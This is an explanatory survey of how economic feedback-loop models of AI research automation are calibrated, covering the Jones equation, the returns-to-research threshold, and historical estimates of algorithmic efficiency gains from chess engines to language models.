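# Calibrating models of AI feedback loops with historical data on AI progress

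## The equations behind feedback-loop models and the parameters they need

Feedback-loop models of AI progress are mathematical models in which better AI raises the output of AI research, and that research produces better AI. Economists and AI researchers use them to study how the pace of progress changes as AI systems take over the work of the people who build them. Progress may accelerate, or it may slow because later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones or because another input, such as computing hardware (compute), runs short.

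Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. They also estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to run about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI's hardware could generate in a day, on the order of 10^13, by the roughly 500,000 that models generated in runs of up to eight hours in one research benchmark. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly imagine a million AIs that each surpass the best human researcher, and ask how much faster AI would then advance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause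 a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better software could plausibly keep progress accelerating even if the stock of hardware stopped growing.

The same equation can produce acceleration or a slowdown, depending on its parameter values. Calibrating a model means choosing those values so that the model reproduces measured facts. For AI feedback loops, these are mostly past gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance) and past growth in research staff, spending and compute. Modellers then run the calibrated model forward into a period when AI does the research.

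### The Jones equation

Most of these models are built around one equation:

dA/dt = theta × A^(1 − beta) × E^lambda

A is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort. Theta is a constant that fixes the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A, and makes the equation easier to read:

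g_A = theta × E^lambda / A^beta

More effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. Lambda measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If lambda is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes a value below one to researchers "stepping on toes", which means they duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination.

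Beta measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With beta at one, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed staff can deliver. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares the effect to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. But old discoveries also help researchers make new ones, and beta reflects the balance of the two effects. When beta is between zero and one, a fixed staff increases A by a larger amount each year but a smaller percentage.

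The equation comes from the study of whole economies. Earlier growth models, such as Paul Romer's from 1990, in effect set beta to zero, which made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. A steadily expanding research workforce would then have made growth speed up. Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a model with beta above zero. In that model, long-run growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and ultimately on population growth.

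In that setting, better technology does not directly supply more researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) changed this by letting machines take over research tasks. Once machines do all of these tasks, the number of machines can grow with the economy, and the paper shows that incomes in its model then become infinite in a finite time if beta is below one. These machines are ordinary capital, which the economy must save to buy. In most models of AI research the loop is shorter, because a gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce directly.

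### Full automation and the threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers is then the compute available for running them divided by the compute that each one uses. If the hardware stays fixed and a software improvement halves the compute per researcher, the workforce doubles. Effort is therefore proportional to efficiency, or E = k × A for some constant k. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

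dA/dt = c × A^(1 + lambda − beta)

where c combines the constants, and dividing by A gives

g_A = c × A^(lambda − beta)

Everything now turns on the sign of lambda minus beta. If lambda is larger, growth speeds up as A rises: the workforce expands faster than the problems get harder. If beta is larger, growth slows. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Modellers usually state the condition in terms of the returns to research, r = lambda/beta, so that progress accelerates when r is above one and fades when r is below it. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + lambda − beta. His r crosses one at the same point but is generally a different number.)

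Above the threshold, A reaches infinity at a finite date under the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues likewise expect r to drop below one eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits. Under other equations, A can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at any finite date.

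The step E = k × A is somewhat questionable. It holds almost by definition if A measures inference efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to run a system of given ability. But the existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to train a system to a given ability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying training efficiency by physical compute gives effective compute, so a company that triples both can train as if it had nine times the hardware.

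Higher training efficiency, however, gives a company a better system but not necessarily more copies of it. To keep effort proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with these gains, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could understate the feedback, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. No one knows whether research effort yields similar returns in the two kinds of efficiency, either. Ord thinks a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any growth in intelligence, so it gives something like a lower bound.

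### The growth-ratio shortcut

The direct way to find r is to fit the Jones equation to a history of A and E. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that with theta, lambda and beta all unknown, a modeller needs the value of A on at least four dates. Noisy measurements increase that number. Most calibrations instead use a shortcut that needs only two growth rates.

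It starts from the growth-rate form of the equation. Taking logarithms gives

log g_A = log theta + lambda × log E − beta × log A

and differentiating with respect to time gives

rate of change of log g_A = lambda × g_E − beta × g_A

where g_E is the growth rate of effort. On a balanced growth path, a period in which effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, the left side is zero. The two terms on the right must then be equal, so

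r = lambda/beta = g_A / g_E

r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. Using cumulative effort gives the same r, because under steady exponential growth the running total doubles as often as the current level.

In an invented example with round numbers, algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers doubles every year. In continuous growth rates (log points per year, where 0.69 means doubling), that is 1.04 for efficiency and 0.69 for effort, so r is 1.5, meaning that each doubling of the workforce has brought 1.5 doublings of efficiency. If AI then replaces the researchers, those 1.5 doublings of efficiency also become 1.5 doublings of the workforce, and the loop accelerates.

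The shortcut is inaccurate when growth is not balanced. The derivation shows that the ratio underestimates the true r if efficiency growth was rising over the period and overestimates it if efficiency growth was falling. Erdil and colleagues, who call this the "naive" method, find that it can still work outside a balanced path if effort has risen steadily and lambda is large, but that it can mislead when lambda is small. Cunningham and colleagues accept it for the past because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they do not expect growth to stay balanced under a strong feedback loop.

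A ratio of growth rates also doesn't determine the individual values of lambda and beta, and the speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between them. Modelers usually assume one and calculate the other. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the whole economy, the default beta for software is 0.32, calculated by dividing an assumed lambda of 0.4 by returns (r) of 1.25 taken from Erdil and colleagues. The stated uncertainty on that beta is about an order of magnitude. Under full automation, with nothing else in short supply, these values would make growth about 6% faster after each doubling of efficiency. Doubling both lambda and beta would leave r at 1.25 but make growth about 12% faster after each doubling.

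### Adding compute to research effort

So far effort has meant people, or AI systems that replace them. Research also uses experimental compute, the hardware time that goes into testing ideas, as distinct from final training runs and from running AI researchers. To combine labour L with experimental compute C, many modellers use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [a × L^rho + (1 − a) × C^rho]^(1/rho)

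Here a is the weight on labour, and sigma = 1/(1 − rho) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If sigma is below one, the inputs are complements. With compute fixed, adding researchers then cannot raise effort past a ceiling, so growth eventually fades for any beta above zero. If sigma is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and labour alone can raise effort without limit. If sigma equals one, the function is Cobb-Douglas, E = L^a × C^(1 − a). Extra labour then always raises effort, but a 1% increase in labour raises it by only about a%, so full automation with fixed compute brings acceleration only if a × r exceeds one. Aghion and colleagues consider a sigma below one the natural case for research tasks in general, because with easier substitution, capital accumulation would produce explosive growth even without further automation. The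 question is less settled for AI, since Forethought notes that algorithmic gains have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware could run more experiments.

The growth ratio also depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies choose their inputs to minimise cost, total effort grows at the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. In the invented case, suppose staff still double every year but account for only half of research spending, and the other half goes on experimental compute, which quadruples every year. Effort then grows by 1.04 log points a year, the same as efficiency, so r falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

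Even that figure is too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI labour grows and hardware does not. With Cobb-Douglas weights of one half, the return to labour alone is 0.5, well below the threshold. All three calculations use the same efficiency record. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases than when every input does, so it is risky to apply an estimate from a study that counted total research spending to the labour-only case.

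### The quantities to estimate and the data for them

A calibration needs growth rates for efficiency and for each research input, along with an estimate or assumption for sigma. Predicting how fast progress would be also requires separate values for lambda and beta. The table lists the available estimates.

| Quantity | Role in the model | Data so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency | Top of the ratio that gives r | Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on scale and on what counts as algorithmic progress | Compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain |
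| Growth in inference efficiency | Size of the AI workforce | The price of running a model of fixed ability falls 9- to 900-fold a year, in a study that Chan and colleagues cite | Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall |
| Growth in human research staff | Research effort | Total staff at leading labs grows two- to threefold a year | Headcounts include people who do no research |
| Growth in experimental compute | Research effort, and a possible bottleneck | The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year; experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Its share of total research spending is unclear |
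| Compute for running AI researchers | AI labour | OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months | No company publishes the amount |
| Sigma | Whether labour can replace compute | One study of AI companies, with inconclusive results | No company has published a controlled trial |
| Lambda, apart from beta | Speed of any acceleration | A meta-analysis of research in other fields, which Erdil and colleagues cite, finds fairly strong diminishing returns | AI research may differ |

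Effort is hard to measure even where figures exist, because someone has to decide whose work counts. Erdil and colleagues note that for computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. A faster-growing measure of effort gives a lower estimate of r.

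Researchers infer efficiency rather than observing it directly, typically as the part of AI's improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. But some algorithmic improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when training compute is plentiful. Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates of software progress from years of rapid compute growth may include gains that depended on the hardware, which would make r look higher than it would be with compute held fixed.

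## Estimating returns to research from chess engines to language models

Economists compared the growth of technologies with the growth of the research behind them before anyone did so for AI software. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) writes growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher delivers. In every area the paper covers, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had dropped sharply. By 2020, for example, the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

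Research productivity can fall while r stays above one. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 doublings over four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The ratio of density doublings to researcher doublings, r, is therefore close to five. Forethought cites earlier estimates of about seven for computing hardware in general and five for AI chips, and adds that these may be somewhat too high.

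For the US economy as a whole, r is much lower. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' estimate, with lambda set to one, is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got 0.25, but they could not rule out a lambda of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that extra researchers had contributed nothing. Productivity and research input rise together so closely that the 66 annual observations carry about as much information on lambda and beta separately as three independent ones would.

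### Chess engines

Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source chess programs, has detailed records of both its progress and the work behind it, which is rare for software. Each time its developers adopt an improvement, they estimate the gain in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. The project also publishes how Elo rises with computing time, so researchers can convert a gain in rating into a gain in efficiency, with about 99 Elo points equivalent to a doubling of speed. Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 in this way. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where developers try out proposed changes.

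The Jones equation describes smooth growth, but Stockfish's record is uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore added a random term that allows for occasional big upward jumps. They estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed series most probable, and repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data to see how much the estimates varied.

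Testing and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, so this time lambda and beta could be estimated separately. The estimates are 0.39 for lambda and 0.48 for beta, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 90% interval is roughly 0.58 to 1.07, so returns above one remain possible. There is also some evidence that testing has an effect (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record, it assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that a model with no effect of testing did. They would have liked stronger evidence. Causation may also run the other way, since people may test more ideas when chess programming looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for that.

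The growth-ratio shortcut fails badly on the same data. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and on the other side of the threshold. The fitted parameters suggest that Stockfish's developers were still finding easier gains, so efficiency was growing faster than it would on a balanced growth path, where the increase in testing would have sustained growth of only about 19% a year. Lambda times the growth of effort is about 0.09 and beta times the growth of efficiency is about 0.26, so efficiency growth should have been falling by about 17% a year.

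*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. It treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress. The chess data have the advantage of measuring how efficiently the program runs, which is the kind of efficiency the feedback loop requires. But they measure research input in tests, which use computing time, so the r of 0.83 may describe the returns to experiments better than the returns to researchers' work.

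### Four fields with less data

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over a period of years. They measured effort by counting the different authors with papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For computer vision, they counted authors with papers that OpenAlex tags as both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

One growth rate cannot determine three unknown parameters, so they used Bayesian inference. They began with a very broad prior distribution, under which r had a median of one and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using the observed growth rate. The table shows the results alongside those for chess.

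| Field | Period | What efficiency measures | Central r | 90% interval | Includes one? | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | Compute to play at a given strength | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 | Yes | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Compute for training | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Yes | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Data for training | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Yes | 1.66 |
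| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Speed of solving | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | No | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Speed of solving | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Yes | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem under linear constraints.

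SAT solvers are the only field whose interval lies entirely above one, but their efficiency figure is among the roughest. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's conclusion that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The growth ratio also implies that the number of authors rose by only about 8% a year, so even a modest rate of progress produces a high r. Epoch AI does not regard any of the four results as statistically significant evidence of returns above one.

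For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the Bayesian medians are almost the same as the simple growth ratios. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency the typical case, and a single average growth rate cannot show whether progress was slowing. If vision research was as far from balanced growth as chess was, we could not tell from these data. All four medians for lambda alone exceed one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of lambda to beta is more reliable than either number alone.

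### Forethought's range of 1 to 4

In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the same five estimates but gave the most weight to computer vision, which they considered the most relevant to frontier AI. Epoch AI had favoured chess for the quality of its data. Eth and Davidson therefore started above the threshold, at 1.4, while Epoch started below it, at 0.83.

Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. A survey of many classes of algorithm found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. They measured effort by US employment in programming, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and by computer science degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. They estimated that effort grew around 7% a year, which gives an r of about four. Using programming jobs alone would give 4.8, and using bachelor's degrees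 alone would give 3.7. Few programmers do research on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this result.

They then adjusted r upwards for progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Fine-tuning, scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) and techniques that make models run faster all add to the gains from better training algorithms. They thought this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again, since a better model can be worth far more than extra copies of an old one. Applying both adjustments in full would raise the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

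With hardware fixed, however, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers could no longer add chips to run more experiments or pick the easy improvements that become available each time computing reaches a new scale. Both ranges are judgements rather than statistical intervals, and the second includes both slowing and accelerating progress. In their simplified model, which ignores duplicated work, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before if r is 0.5, but only 71% as long if r is 2. Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed much further.

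### Language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill added estimates for language models, which none of the earlier published estimates had covered. They used the same Bayesian method and measured effort by the number of papers in each field. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex places under both natural language processing and deep learning. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9.

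The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval lies above one. The 2024 intervals for vision and reinforcement learning both included one, and Ho and Whitfill say their own estimates range from below this threshold to above it. Chan and colleagues calculated from the central figures that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back.

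Paper counts are a poor measure of work at AI companies, where many people train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, OpenAI's headcount grew by 0.85 log points (2.3-fold) a year and its spending on compute by 1.3 log points (3.7-fold) a year. They estimated that training efficiency grew by 1.1 log points (threefold) a year.

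With headcount as the only input, r is 1.3. But research also uses compute, which Ho and Whitfill estimate at about two-thirds of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute implies a share of 59%, and a fuller accounting that includes staff equity raises it to about 75%. When the two inputs are weighted by spending, effort grows by 1.15 log points a year and r falls to 0.96. It stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the whole range of compute shares. The estimate for language models therefore falls from clearly above the threshold to just below it when effort is measured by one company's inputs instead of by papers. Even the lower estimate depends on compute continuing to grow along with labour.

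Both calculations assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Researchers disagree widely about that rate, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have increased it. Most of the data also predate the automation of coding. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

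A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also puts the returns close to one, at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It concerns how much research AI systems can do per unit of compute used to run them, on tasks they can already perform. The interval is wide largely because his sources differ by a factor of ten on the rate of efficiency progress.

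### Who counts as a researcher

OpenAI's own research inputs don't include the work of outsiders whose ideas it uses. For example, transformers commonly use residual connections, which pass information around a network's layers, and Ho and Whitfill trace this technique largely to computer vision research. A count of language researchers misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of research that has never helped a language model.

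The estimate of r depends heavily on whose work is counted, as a hypothetical case shows. A leading laboratory has 1,000 researchers and doubles its staff every year. Another 9,000 people work on AI elsewhere, and their number grows by 20% a year. Training efficiency triples annually. If only the laboratory's staff count, r is 1.6. If all 10,000 people count equally, the workforce grows by 28% in the first year, and r is 4.5. If an outsider contributes half as much as an insider, r is 3.7, and if an outsider contributes a twentieth as much, r is 2.0.

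Ho and Whitfill expect that including academia would raise their company-based estimate, since academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies. They also see a reason to leave most academics out, since ideas from outside the companies may be less useful if they fail at the scale of frontier models. No one has measured how much weight academic research should get. Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty when they considered studying the falling price of light. Progress had come from electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and they could not construct a series that captured all the relevant research.

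The average ability of researchers can also change as a field expands. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by a proxy for researchers' wages, the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. Erdil and colleagues object that a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. In a field that is already large, doubling the budget may also push up wages or bring in less productive people. If so, effective effort has grown more slowly than spending, and r is higher than the spending figures suggest.

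### Greenblatt's argument from company trends

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combined several of these adjustments to argue that the historical record leans slightly towards a software-only explosion. He put the chance that one is feasible at roughly 50%. He estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of frontier performance falls three- to fourfold a year. Meanwhile, the amount of hardware companies use has grown about fourfold a year, and the staff working on language models has roughly tripled annually. He counted this tripling as a doubling because he thought the average quality of the staff was falling, then reduced it to 1.6-fold to allow for the inefficiency of many people working in parallel.

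Greenblatt then separated the contributions of labour and compute. He guessed, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. He concluded that doubling labour would multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by about 2.3, which is more than two, so the loop would accelerate.

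This calculation contained a mistake, which Greenblatt accepted when another writer pointed it out. He had divided one yearly multiple by another, which gives a different answer if the period is six months or two years. A ratio of growth rates does not have this problem. With algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, the same inputs give returns of 1.5 when labour and compute grow together, and 0.90 when only labour grows. Progress of fourfold a year raises the labour-only figure to 0.99, so both labour-only figures are just below the threshold. They are also sensitive to the guess about compute. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would be three times slower instead of 2.5 times, 0.90 becomes 0.72.

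The rest of the argument depends on how much extra research labour a gain in training efficiency provides. Greenblatt first guessed that doubling efficiency slightly more than doubles labour output, which would raise 0.90 to 0.99. Davidson replied that the effect is closer to two doublings, because the gain makes models smarter as well as cheaper to run, and this would give 1.8. Greenblatt found this largely persuasive and raised his probability to about 60%. The estimate of extra labour decides the outcome but has the least data behind it, since the evidence for the larger figure consists of small machine-learning experiments and studies of how productivity varies among people.

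Davidson also doubted some of the assumptions about hardware. Compute could become more of a constraint as AI labour grew. If researchers could think ten billion times faster, more thinking would add almost nothing and only more hardware would help, so a fixed labour exponent of 0.6 cannot hold throughout an explosion. He also made a point that supports Greenblatt's conclusion, which is that frontier training runs have grown about as fast as the hardware, so the number of experiments that companies can run near the frontier may hardly have increased. If so, hardware contributed less to past progress than assumed, and labour contributed more.

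## How much algorithmic progress there has been apart from growing compute

Every estimate of r starts from a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, which researchers usually calculate as a remainder, the part of AI's improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the standard assumption as

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is training efficiency, and C is an index of capability that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms never changed. A is then C divided by T. If capability rises twelvefold on this index while compute rises fourfold, efficiency must have tripled. Economists calculate total factor productivity as a similar remainder.

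Researchers estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growing compute doesn't explain, so if they underestimate how much extra compute helps, they overestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. The historical record offers little evidence for checking these estimates, because compute and algorithms improved over the same years and often inside the same companies. For example, it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the same techniques. The estimates of algorithmic progress also include anything else that improved, such as training data.

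### Estimates from past models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each language model's performance to its size, the amount of text it learned from and its date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which later work often rounds to three. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a similar halving time of nine months.

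The 2024 model assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Companies with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, and ignoring this can lead the model to attribute the effects of compute to algorithms, or the reverse. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the resulting estimate of algorithmic progress could be too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval around the 2024 estimate has also widened, to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

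Other researchers pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. This requires fewer assumptions, but there are often only a handful of models at each level, so a single pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

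Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated algorithmic progress as part of a forecast of how long a task AI systems can complete. Tadepalli reports their central figure as 1.27 log points, or about 3.5-fold, a year. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year. He includes post-training, the later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, and notes that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. But companies publish very little about the compute they use for post-training, and Ho says his estimate might change from day to day.

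All these figures concern training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress in inference from the prices providers charge to run open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, it finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.22-fold a year. Tadepalli considers this the right quantity for a feedback loop, but the estimate rests on a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the rate depends strongly on the score chosen. Developers can also cut a model's inference compute tenfold by using roughly ten to a hundred times as much compute to train it.

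| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) | 0.99 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) | 0.92 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute, mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) | 1.27 |
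| Ho | All training compute, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.30 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference compute, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 1.17 |

Most of the central figures are close to threefold, which is some reason to believe that efficiency has improved severalfold each year. But the training estimates rely on similar data, and most of them assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

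### Retraining older designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and retuned the learning rate after each change. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

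Most innovations saved little compute. A newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships) improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44-fold. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, improved it 1.87-fold. Newer learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

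The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components gives a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four together, they measured a difference of only 1.33-fold. They suggest that old components work better with each other than inside a modern design. Combining the separately measured effects of single innovations would therefore exaggerate total progress.

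They next compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before them. At 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, all the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' work had suggested a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

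Most of this gap closes if the transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes and fitted curves in which the loss above an irreducible floor falls as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute makes its efficiency advantage about 2.4 times larger. A 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the exponent.

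The benefit of a second innovation also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but in 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that they should spend much more of it on more training data. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much efficiency developers would lose by following the older advice. The loss was small for modest training runs and greater for larger ones.

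At the scale of leading training runs in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they put the gains between 2012 and 2023 at:

- 352-fold from the switch to transformers
- 3.7-fold from the better balance between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything that did not depend on scale

Multiplied together, these give about 3,360-fold, of which roughly 1,300-fold depended on scale and the remaining 2.6-fold did not. Tadepalli uses numbers from an earlier version of the paper, which had a total of 6,930-fold and a scale-dependent part of 2,700-fold, but the same 2.6-fold remainder. Over eleven years, 3,360-fold is 2.1-fold a year, while 2.6-fold is only about 9% a year.

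Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of algorithmic gains to the switch to the transformer. Ho and colleagues had estimated its benefit at about sevenfold, or 20% of all algorithmic gains on a logarithmic scale, and saw no clear slowdown in progress after its release in 2017. Much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas after 2017 may have come from developers getting more out of the transformer as their training runs grew.

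The size of the effect is uncertain because the largest LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the headline result extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond that. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in each of these checks.

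Because some efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of identical design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, which the researchers assume need twice as much compute for the same performance at any scale.

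### What happens when compute stops growing

In a software intelligence explosion, hardware is fixed by definition, so gains that depend on larger training runs would not continue. To show how much this could matter, Cunningham and colleagues replace the standard assumption with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The function min(A, T) takes the smaller of the two values. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 1,000. Improving A tenfold, to 100, raises capability to 10,000. But improving it another tenfold doesn't change capability, because min(A, T) is still 100. The better algorithms only become useful once training compute grows. If T also rises to 1,000, capability reaches one million.

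Someone who calculated algorithmic progress as the capability gain left over after dividing out compute growth would not notice this limit while compute was growing. If A is larger than T, capability equals T squared. A fourfold increase in compute then raises capability 16-fold, and dividing by the compute increase leaves an apparent fourfold improvement in algorithms, even though no one has found a new algorithm. This apparent progress stops when compute stops growing.

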